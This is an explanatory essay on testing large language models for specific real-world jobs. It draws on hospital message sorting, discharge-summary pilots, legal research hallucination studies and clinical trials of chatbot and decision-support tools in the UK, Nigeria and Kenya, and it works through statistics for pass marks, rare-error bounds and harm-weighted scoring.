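In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a clinical team in London chose 52 hospital stays to cover a range of specialties, lengths of stay and patient backgrounds. Deliberately varying the sample is a good way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting error rate is not the one staff would see. The team developed the system on 43 stays and tested it on the other nine. They were right to separate the two sets, because a prompt adjusted to particular cases will do better on those cases than on new ones, but nine cases is a very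 small test set.

The evaluator also has to remove information the model would not have when doing the task in practice. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that should recognise sepsis but receives a record that already mentions the antibiotics. In the hospital's archive, the equivalent would be a clerk's note that reads "forwarded to billing".

### Agreeing on the right answers

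It is safer to have two experienced people label each message independently, following a written protocol, than to use the clerks' old choices as the answer key. Those choices are convenient, but clerks make mistakes. The protocol has to specify in advance which desk should get awkward messages, such as one that both asks for a refill and disputes a bill.

If the two people often disagree, the protocol is unclear or the task has no single right answer. Simple agreement can mislead, since two people who both label nearly everything "routine" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

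κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI tools for legal research. A fourth person, who had seen only the written criteria, re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original markers on 85.4% of them. The reported kappa of 0.77 implies that pₑ was about 0.365, since (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77. Magesh and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though the fourth person still disagreed with the original markers on about one answer in seven.

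Summaries are harder to mark. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries on several qualities. The confidence intervals for their agreement were wide, with lower limits between 0.25 and 0.34 for four of the qualities. Of the 35 lowest scores for correctness, 26 came from cases where the dates after surgery appeared wrong. A protocol for such a test should therefore state how to count days after surgery.

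### Weighting errors by harm

Two systems with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the hospital tests three systems on 1,000 messages, 50 of them urgent. Its nurses decide that sending an urgent message to the wrong desk is 50 times as bad as misrouting a routine one.

| System | Accuracy | Routine messages misrouted | Urgent messages misrouted | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
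| A | 96% | 38 | 2 | 38 + 2 × 50 = 138 |
| B | 96% | 26 | 14 | 26 + 14 × 50 = 726 |
| C | 98% | 15 | 5 | 15 + 5 × 50 = 265 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's errors are more than five times as harmful. A is better than B whenever an urgent error is worse than a routine one, whatever the exact weight. The weight does affect the choice between A and C. C makes half as many errors as A and is better if an urgent error is less than about eight times as bad as a routine one. The nurses should therefore agree on the weight before they see the results.

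Medical evaluators can use existing scales to grade how much harm a system's failures could cause. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used the World Health Organization's harm categories. If staff had followed the system's advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In the one potentially severe failure, the system recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, because it did not account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. The study warns that the results may look good partly because reviewing long-term medicines offers few chances for a catastrophic error.

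The error count should also include omissions, because an evaluator who checks only what a summary contains will not notice a missing allergy. The NOHARM benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), distinguishes severe harm caused by a model's recommendations from severe harm caused by its omissions.

### The pass mark and the number of cases

The hospital's clerks send 4% of messages to the wrong desk, so the hospital might require the model to misdirect fewer than 4%. The hospital should write down this limit before the test. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on the project and measures an error rate of 4.6% may raise the limit to 5%.

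The rule has to allow for chance. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 4%, the hospital would need to see no more than 29 errors in 1,000 messages. A model with a true error rate of 3% would pass that test slightly less than half the time. With 3,000 messages and the same confidence level, it would pass about 90% of the time. The number of messages should therefore depend on how far below the threshold the hospital expects the model's error rate to be.

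Serious errors are usually rare, and a test may not find any. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no serious errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no serious errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single serious error considerably raises the number of cases needed to establish the same bound.

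| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 |

Requiring 300 cases without a serious error also rejects many good systems. A model that makes a serious error once in 500 cases has only a 55% chance of passing.

The n in this calculation has to count only cases in which the error could have happened. Of 300 consecutive messages, only about 15 would be urgent. If the model handles all 15 correctly, the true rate at which it misroutes urgent messages could still be as high as 18%. To get the bound down to 1%, the hospital would need 300 urgent messages, which means going through about 6,000 messages or searching the archive for urgent ones. If the hospital adds urgent messages to the test, it has to weight the results by how common each kind of message is before reporting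 an overall rate.

The same problem affects subgroups. McKinney and colleagues advise planning separate analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. The hospital might add a group for patients who write in a second language. If they wrote only 30 of 300 clean messages, the upper bound for them is about 10%. Messages from the same patient are not fully independent, so 300 messages from 60 people provide less evidence than 300 from 300 people.

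### Fixing the system under test

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, including the model, the prompt, the settings and the software that prepares the input. McKinney and colleagues recommend a locked model version and a new session for each case, so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan describes how the company Voiceflow had a test for classifying users' requests, which allowed it to notice a 10% drop in performance after it moved to a newer version of GPT-3.5.

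The surrounding software should be tested with the same care. If a filter cuts messages off after 1,000 characters, a test that gives the model the full text will not show that the deployed system misses requests patients make at the end of longer messages.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues did much of this for the single task of answering legal research questions with citations. They tested commercial tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to an LLM to write the answer. Vendors had made strong claims for the method. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

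The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, so that they could not later drop the ones that gave inconvenient results:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is a hallucination, even though the conclusion is right and the case exists. A yes without a citation is incomplete, as is a refusal.

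The last column below leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the other figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

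Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If the risk per word were the same for both, Lexis+ AI's error rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at 350 words, so length would explain a little under half of the gap between 21% and 44%.

Because the test covered one task, the researchers could also look for causes. They found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often where the tool had retrieved useful documents but misread them. In one answer, it attributed the defendant's position to the court. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations. A developer could use these findings to decide what to fix first.

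### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and templates and which the company said was not intended for researching primary law. The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they ran the same questions on it in May 2024. They also rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination, which changed the results very little. The Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

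LexisNexis objected that the definition of hallucination was too broad and said its own analysis found a much lower rate. It stood by its promise of hallucination-free linked citations, meaning that users can click through to the source. A link protects lawyers against invented cases but not against real cases that held the opposite of what the tool claimed, which appeared several times in the test. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version just after the researchers finished testing. That is a good reason not to apply the 17% figure to the new version, but it does not show that the new version was better.

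According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters found the Westlaw tool to be about 90% accurate in its own tests. The company used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third resolving disagreements. This figure and the one from Magesh and colleagues could both be right, because the two tests used different questions. Suppose a tool answers 95% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones correctly. If 90% of customers' questions are routine, its accuracy in use is 89.5%, but on a test made up only of hard questions it is 40%. Magesh and colleagues designed their test to be challenging, and they state that it does not estimate the error rate for all the questions lawyers ask. Outsiders cannot check the company's figure without its questions and answers. A law firm can avoid the dispute by testing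 the tool on questions from its own files.

Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, objects in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that a single error rate mixes errors with very different consequences. He thinks a wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice it. He considers entirely wrong answers more dangerous but says they are rare. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, consider wrong references potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot.

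The two sides disagree about whether lawyers check the tool's answers, but neither measured this. Some lawyers do not check them. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because it omits errors that lawyers caught and filings that nobody challenged. Dahn is right that errors should be weighted by harm, but the weights have to depend on how carefully the firm's lawyers read the sources.

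### Newer tests of legal products

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 test of legal research products, compared the products with lawyers, which the Stanford study did not do. Law firms contributed 200 questions typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products (80%), but its sources were weaker.

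The lawyers may have lost marks for writing shorter answers. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. If vendors that expect a poor result tend to stay out, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

Every participant except ChatGPT did worse on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction's law, and the average score on these questions was 14 points lower than on the others. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of work directly in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. Their 1,647 yes-or-no questions ask whether a particular US state has a given rule on unemployment insurance, such as one that lets it deduct food stamp debts from a person's payments. The answer key came from tables that government lawyers had spent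 six months compiling. Some of the same researchers had helped to develop STARA, a research tool.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools are only six points apart in accuracy, but their errors differ. Westlaw AI finds nearly all the rules, but half the rules it reports do not exist. Lexis+ AI reports fewer false rules but misses 71% of the real ones. A lawyer who must not overlook any state's rule and has time to check each result would be better off with Westlaw AI.

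The set-up also affected the answers. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information that the other tools received.

The answer key was also incomplete. STARA listed 181 rules that were missing from the government tables, and the researchers confirmed that 135 of them were real. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not check all the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so this figure is not comparable with the scores for Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. On three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8. An evaluator who rechecks the key only where one system disagrees with it will tend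 to raise that system's score.

### Discharge summaries at Stanford

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. Its main section, the hospital course, describes what happened during the stay. Stanford University (2026) reports on a pilot in which an AI system drafted this section for real patients. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

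The pilot ran for ten weeks from August 2025 on one general medical unit with 11 doctors. Every night at midnight, the system gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all the doctors' signed notes from a patient's stay, and the doctor in charge received a draft by email with a feedback form. Doctors could use, edit or ignore the draft, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The form had questions about errors and about the harm the draft could cause if left unedited.

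*MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract named after the system it describes, reports that the system produced 384 drafts and that doctors used 219 of them, with edits. The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts, of which 25 left something out, 20 contained an inaccuracy and 2 contained a hallucination. They judged that 88 could not have caused harm, nine were unlikely to cause mild harm, two were likely or extremely likely to cause mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

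This design is good because the cases were live, the doctors knew the patients, and the form recorded the kind of error separately from its severity. The gap between 25% with omissions and 12% with any potential for harm shows why an error rate alone would have been hard to interpret.

The main weakness is that the doctors chose which drafts to rate. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). A doctor who discarded a bad draft may not have bothered to rate it. If 12% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused ones had some potential for harm, the overall rate would be about 20%. The hospital could have avoided this uncertainty by choosing 100 drafts at random and paying doctors to rate all of them.

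The sample is also too small to rule out rare errors. None of the 100 rated drafts was likely to cause severe harm, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such drafts at 3%. One was likely to cause moderate harm, for an upper bound of 4.7%. These bounds assume that the rated drafts were typical of the rest. The researchers concluded that such systems may be used in care "with minimal safety risk". That is reasonable if a doctor reads and corrects the drafts, but the data would not support sending them out unread.

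The error rates were not compared with those of doctors, whose own summaries also contain mistakes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared a different system with physicians on 100 general medical admissions. To bring each summary up to a quality standard, physicians changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The AI was worse in only one respect, which was that its drafts contained more confabulations (invented details), and a hospital that measured only the amount of editing would have missed this.

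### Objections to narrow tests

Narrow tests take a lot of expert time. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on each of 300 summaries, the marking alone takes 100 hours. Magesh and colleagues had to paste every question into the vendors' websites by hand and read the cases the tools cited. An evaluator can save time by having a second expert mark only a sample, as Magesh and colleagues did, or by using an LLM judge whose marks people spot-check. For a task with fixed labels, such as sorting messages, experts do most of the work only once. Whether the rest is worth doing depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

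The samples are usually small. A small test cannot rule out rare errors, but it is very likely to find common ones. An error that affects 10% of cases will appear at least once in 50 cases more than 99% of the time. A hospital can start with 50 cases, fix or reject a system that fails, and test several hundred only if the system passes. The hospital can also keep checking random samples after launch to gather more evidence on rare errors.

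Results from one hospital may not apply at others. McKinney and colleagues warn that a system developed at one hospital may be too closely fitted to it, and recommend testing it at others. The patients in the Stanford pilot were less ill than many hospital patients, and all the drafts went to senior doctors. This limits what another hospital can learn from the pilot, but not its usefulness to the unit that ran it. Another hospital can still reuse the form, the protocol and the list of common errors, so it mainly needs new cases.

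Finally, the system keeps changing. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 have newer versions, so the rates measured then are now mainly of historical interest. A buyer also can't assume that a new version is better. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research that found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

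Retesting takes little work when the answers are labels, because the hospital can run its thousand messages again and compare the results with the stored key. If the answers are summaries, someone has to read the new ones. A contract that requires the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version available for a few weeks would give the hospital time to retest. The hospital should also hold some cases back, since Magesh and colleagues point out that a vendor can correct the errors a test reveals without solving the general problem.

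### When broader evidence can replace local cases

A hospital need not always start from nothing. Suppose other hospitals have tested the same message sorter on m urgent messages without a serious error. If the hospital counts each of those cases as a fraction w of a local one, and then sees no serious errors in n cases of its own, the upper bound is roughly

3 / (n + wm)

If the model handled 400 cases elsewhere without an error and w = 0.5, those cases count as 200 local ones. The hospital then needs only 100 urgent messages of its own, instead of 300, to reach a bound of 1%.

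Choosing w means judging how similar the settings are. It can be fairly high if the other hospitals used the same version and prompt, defined a serious error in the same way and received similar messages. Results from several sites help with this judgement. If five hospitals found overall error rates between 2% and 3%, a sixth can expect a similar rate. If the rates ranged from 1% to 9%, local conditions evidently matter, and w should be close to zero.

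A high score on a medical exam should not count towards the total, because exam questions don't test whether the model would send an urgent message to billing. In Yan's experience, ready-made tests barely correlate with performance in a particular application. This is one practitioner's observation, but MedQA scores are also only weakly linked to accuracy on patient records. A broad test can still help the evaluator decide what to test. For example, legal research tools do badly on questions that span several states, so a firm with many such questions should put more of them in its test.

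Evidence from other hospitals is least useful for errors with a local cause. If patients at one hospital call the urgent-care line "the blue number", messages from other hospitals won't show whether the model understands the phrase. With 100 local urgent messages, the hospital has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 3% of them. If the problem affects 1%, the hospital has a 37% chance of seeing no examples, however many messages the model has handled correctly elsewhere.

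## From doing the task to helping the people who use it

If a message sorter passes its local test, the hospital knows that it usually picks the right desk when it works alone. A hospital that gives the sorter to its clerks as an aid needs to know more than that. It is relying on three separate claims:

1. The model does the task well on its own.
2. A person who uses the model does the task better than they would without it.
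3. The people whom the work serves are better off, for instance because patients get answers sooner.

A single-task assessment can establish the first claim but leaves the others open. Suppose the model picks the right desk for 97% of messages and the clerks for 96%. The clerks now check the model's choices. They correct half of its errors, but they also change 2% of its right choices to wrong ones. If m is the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the clerks correct and w the share of its right choices that they spoil, their accuracy together is

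m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c = 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.966

The clerks do slightly better with the model than without it, but the model would do better on its own. If the clerks spoiled 4% of the right choices, the combined accuracy would be 94.6%, lower than the clerks' accuracy without the model. A test on old messages measures m but not c or w. Even perfect sorting would not get patients an answer much sooner if their messages then waited two days for a nurse.

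The same gap exists in law. The lawyers in the Vals AI test of legal research products worked without generative AI, so the test does not show whether using one of the products improves a lawyer's research.

### Chatbots and the public

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The 1,298 participants were adults chosen to represent the UK population. They read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. They then said what might be wrong and chose what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

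The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

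| Measure | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A test that only covered naming conditions would have made the models look ready for this job. But the models were already weak at choosing a course of action, which is what a sick person has to decide, so a narrow test of that task would have given an earlier warning.

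Some of the failures began with what people typed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones. The researchers attributed about half the mistakes to users.

The models also contributed. Two participants given the same headache scenario described it to GPT-4o in slightly different words. One wrote of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis, so the first reply was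 poor even based on what that user had written.

The trial has two main limits. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented scenario. Someone in pain can answer a follow-up question that the scenario does not cover, though they may also be frightened or play down their symptoms. The trial also tested whether people made better decisions, not whether their health improved, because nobody in it was ill.

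The three models are also old, all dating from 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the one it supplied. The company told reporters that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to break the drop from 95% to 34% into parts. They started with the benchmark and made it more like real use one step at a time.

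| Who describes the case, and how | Who gives the final answer | Correct condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, in one complete message | The model | 95% | |
| Participants, in one message | The model | 83% | 12 points |
| Participants, in a conversation | The model | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants, in a conversation | The participant | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first two drops, 31 points in total, to task assumptions and the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, mainly that the user will adopt the model's answer. This fits what Sivanathan and colleagues observed: the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but the participant's final decision did not include it.

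The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had switched to conversations first, while doctors still described the cases, and accuracy had fallen only from 95% to 88%, because a conversation does little harm if the first message contains every fact. Switching to the participants' descriptions would then have lowered accuracy to 64%. The conversation would account for 7 points instead of 19, and the participants' wording for 24 instead of 12, but the total drop would still be 31 points.

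That total is fixed only if the human decision comes last. If participants had first read the model's answers to the doctors' complete descriptions, and 70% had then named the right condition, human decisions would account for 25 points and the task for 36. Raman and colleagues describe their method as a rough way to rank assumptions and do not expect the numbers to hold for other studies.

The two drops are about equal in percentage points, but the second is larger proportionally. The share of correct answers fell by about a third with the more realistic task (from 95% to 64%), then by nearly half between the model's answer and the participant's (from 64% to 34%).

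A better benchmark could therefore have closed about half of the gap by predicting 64% instead of 95%, but it would not have helped any user. It would also have needed real conversations, because Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated users did not predict the problems that real users had. Researchers had to observe people making decisions to find the remaining 30 points of the gap.

If a newer model identified the right condition in 90% of conversations, and people still ended up with that condition in 53% of those cases (34/64), they would be right about 48% of the time. At the same rate, even a perfect model would get them only to 53%. That rate might be higher if the model gave one clear recommendation instead of a list.

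### Health workers in Nigeria

Professionals might make better use of a model than the public does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The users were 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor when clinics are understaffed.

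Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan and could revise it after an LLM commented on it. Next, a doctor at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check the plans against laboratory results.

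The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share in the revised plans was only 0.9 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling 2.5 points from 38%.

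The laboratory results show whether the health workers tested the right patients:

- For malaria, the revised plans dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.
- For anaemia, they added 27 tests, one of them positive.
- For urinary infection, they added 15 tests, one of them positive.

Fewer pointless malaria tests are a real saving. The 27 extra anaemia tests were less useful, because they found only one case. About 11% of the screened patients had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. This suggests that the LLM could not identify which patients to test, but random selection would find one case or none about 19% of the time.

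The researchers also used GPT-5 to classify the LLM's advice. The LLM made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers showed little ability to tell the two kinds apart, following 37% of the suggestions that moved the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. A hospital that relies on staff to catch a model's errors is assuming that they can do this much better.

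Incomplete notes explain only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, since the clinic doctors also failed to order tests for most patients with anaemia. Senior academic doctors who reviewed the written notes of 59 patients were more positive about the LLM. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic doctors may have known that the treatment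 was unlikely to work for these patients. The researchers picked patients with large or changing harm ratings, so the 59 do not represent the rest.

An evaluator who had only asked the health workers, or only had experts read the notes, would have concluded that the tool clearly worked.

### Penda Health's trial in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit, has some of the most favourable evidence from real clinics. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses it to support clinical officers, who treat patients with a three-year diploma. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby, a diagnosis that a specialist confirmed.

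In Penda's first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. But as Abaluck and colleagues point out, reviewers judged quality from the records, which omit anything the clinician missed or chose not to write down.

A larger trial then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

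| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | | | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The last two rows come from an expert review of 2,000 visits, which found that officers with the tool wrote better diagnoses and plans. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this finding in its headline. But patients did not clearly benefit, and officers with and without the tool did not differ significantly in how they prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure.

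In the treatment failure row, the raw rate was higher with the tool, but the odds ratio is below 1, which favours the tool. The odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and officers. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever is on duty, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. Still, the estimate changes direction after adjustment, which is a reason for caution.

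The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but their range includes no effect. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more to account for patients sharing the same officer. The researchers conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. The tool costs four cents per patient, so even a modest benefit could be well worth the money.

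As in Nigeria, good advice often went unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in just 28% of cases.

Clinicians can also follow bad advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of LLM support in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where the LLM made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted it at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all visits, although no patient came to harm as a result.

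### American doctors with a newer model

The clearest benefit comes from a trial with a 2026 model. *First, do NOHARM*, which introduced the benchmark of real consultation cases, also reports a randomised study of 101 American generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote management plans for six written cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans lost more points for errors that could cause more serious harm.

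The doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many of the leading models did alone. They used GPT-5.4 only briefly, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case, and often left out appropriate advice from the model. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, because the doctors and the model made different mistakes.

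The scoring may exaggerate how much the doctors missed. It often counted a step as missing when the plan only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. The study also used written cases, so it shows that a strong model can help doctors write better plans, but it doesn't show that patients do better as a result.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

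Raman and colleagues want evaluators to find such gaps before deployment. They propose a BenchmarkCard, a short form that lists the assumptions built into a benchmark. The benchmark's designers fill in their part once, and anyone considering a particular use then notes which assumptions hold for that use. The table summarises their card for the model-only test in the Oxford trial.

| Question | Type of assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold when patients use the model? |
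|---|---|---|---|
| What is the test for? | | Measuring how well an LLM identifies conditions and the right level of care | Patients want a medical assistant |
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Three doctors wrote them and four reviewed them | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the cases contain all the facts needed? | Task | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave facts out or get them wrong |
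| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, there is a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | How often the LLM is right | No, the result also depends on what the patient does |

A hospital choosing among several benchmarks can use the cards to find the one closest to its plans. If every card has as many mismatches as this one, the hospital knows that none of the scores is a good guide.

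The card only identifies the assumptions. Raman and colleagues propose testing them in five stages:

1. Run the benchmark, then compare its card with the intended use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as messages that real patients have written.
3. Measure how much the model's performance drops on these data. If the drop is large, improve the model and test it again.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how much is already known about them. There may, for example, be good earlier research on how often patients follow a chatbot's advice.
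5. Test the most important remaining ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. If one fails, change the model, the measure or the way people use the model.

For the chatbots in the Oxford trial, the third stage would have revealed the fall to 64% before anyone paid for a trial with a control group. In the fifth stage, researchers would have learned whether people follow the model's advice. If nearly everyone did, measuring the quality of the advice would be enough. If not, the developer could add reminders or a clearer final recommendation and test again.

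One objection is the cost. Raman and colleagues reply that testing the task assumptions takes only a few samples from the intended setting. That is optimistic, because an evaluator would need about 100 messages from doctors and another 100 from patients for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 83%. This is still far cheaper than a trial, and a model that fails at this stage doesn't go on to one.

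Even if practitioners already know that patients write differently from doctors, they may not know which difference matters most. Few people would have guessed that switching to a conversation would lower performance more than switching to patients' own words.

The method relies heavily on judgement, because practitioners decide when a gap is small enough to move on. They should set that limit in advance, as with the pass mark in a local test. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions.

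### When the model has already been replaced

Trials take time, and developers replace models quickly. Penda's trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared about a year later. By then, GPT-4o was several generations old. A developer can fairly say that such a trial tests a product nobody would now choose.

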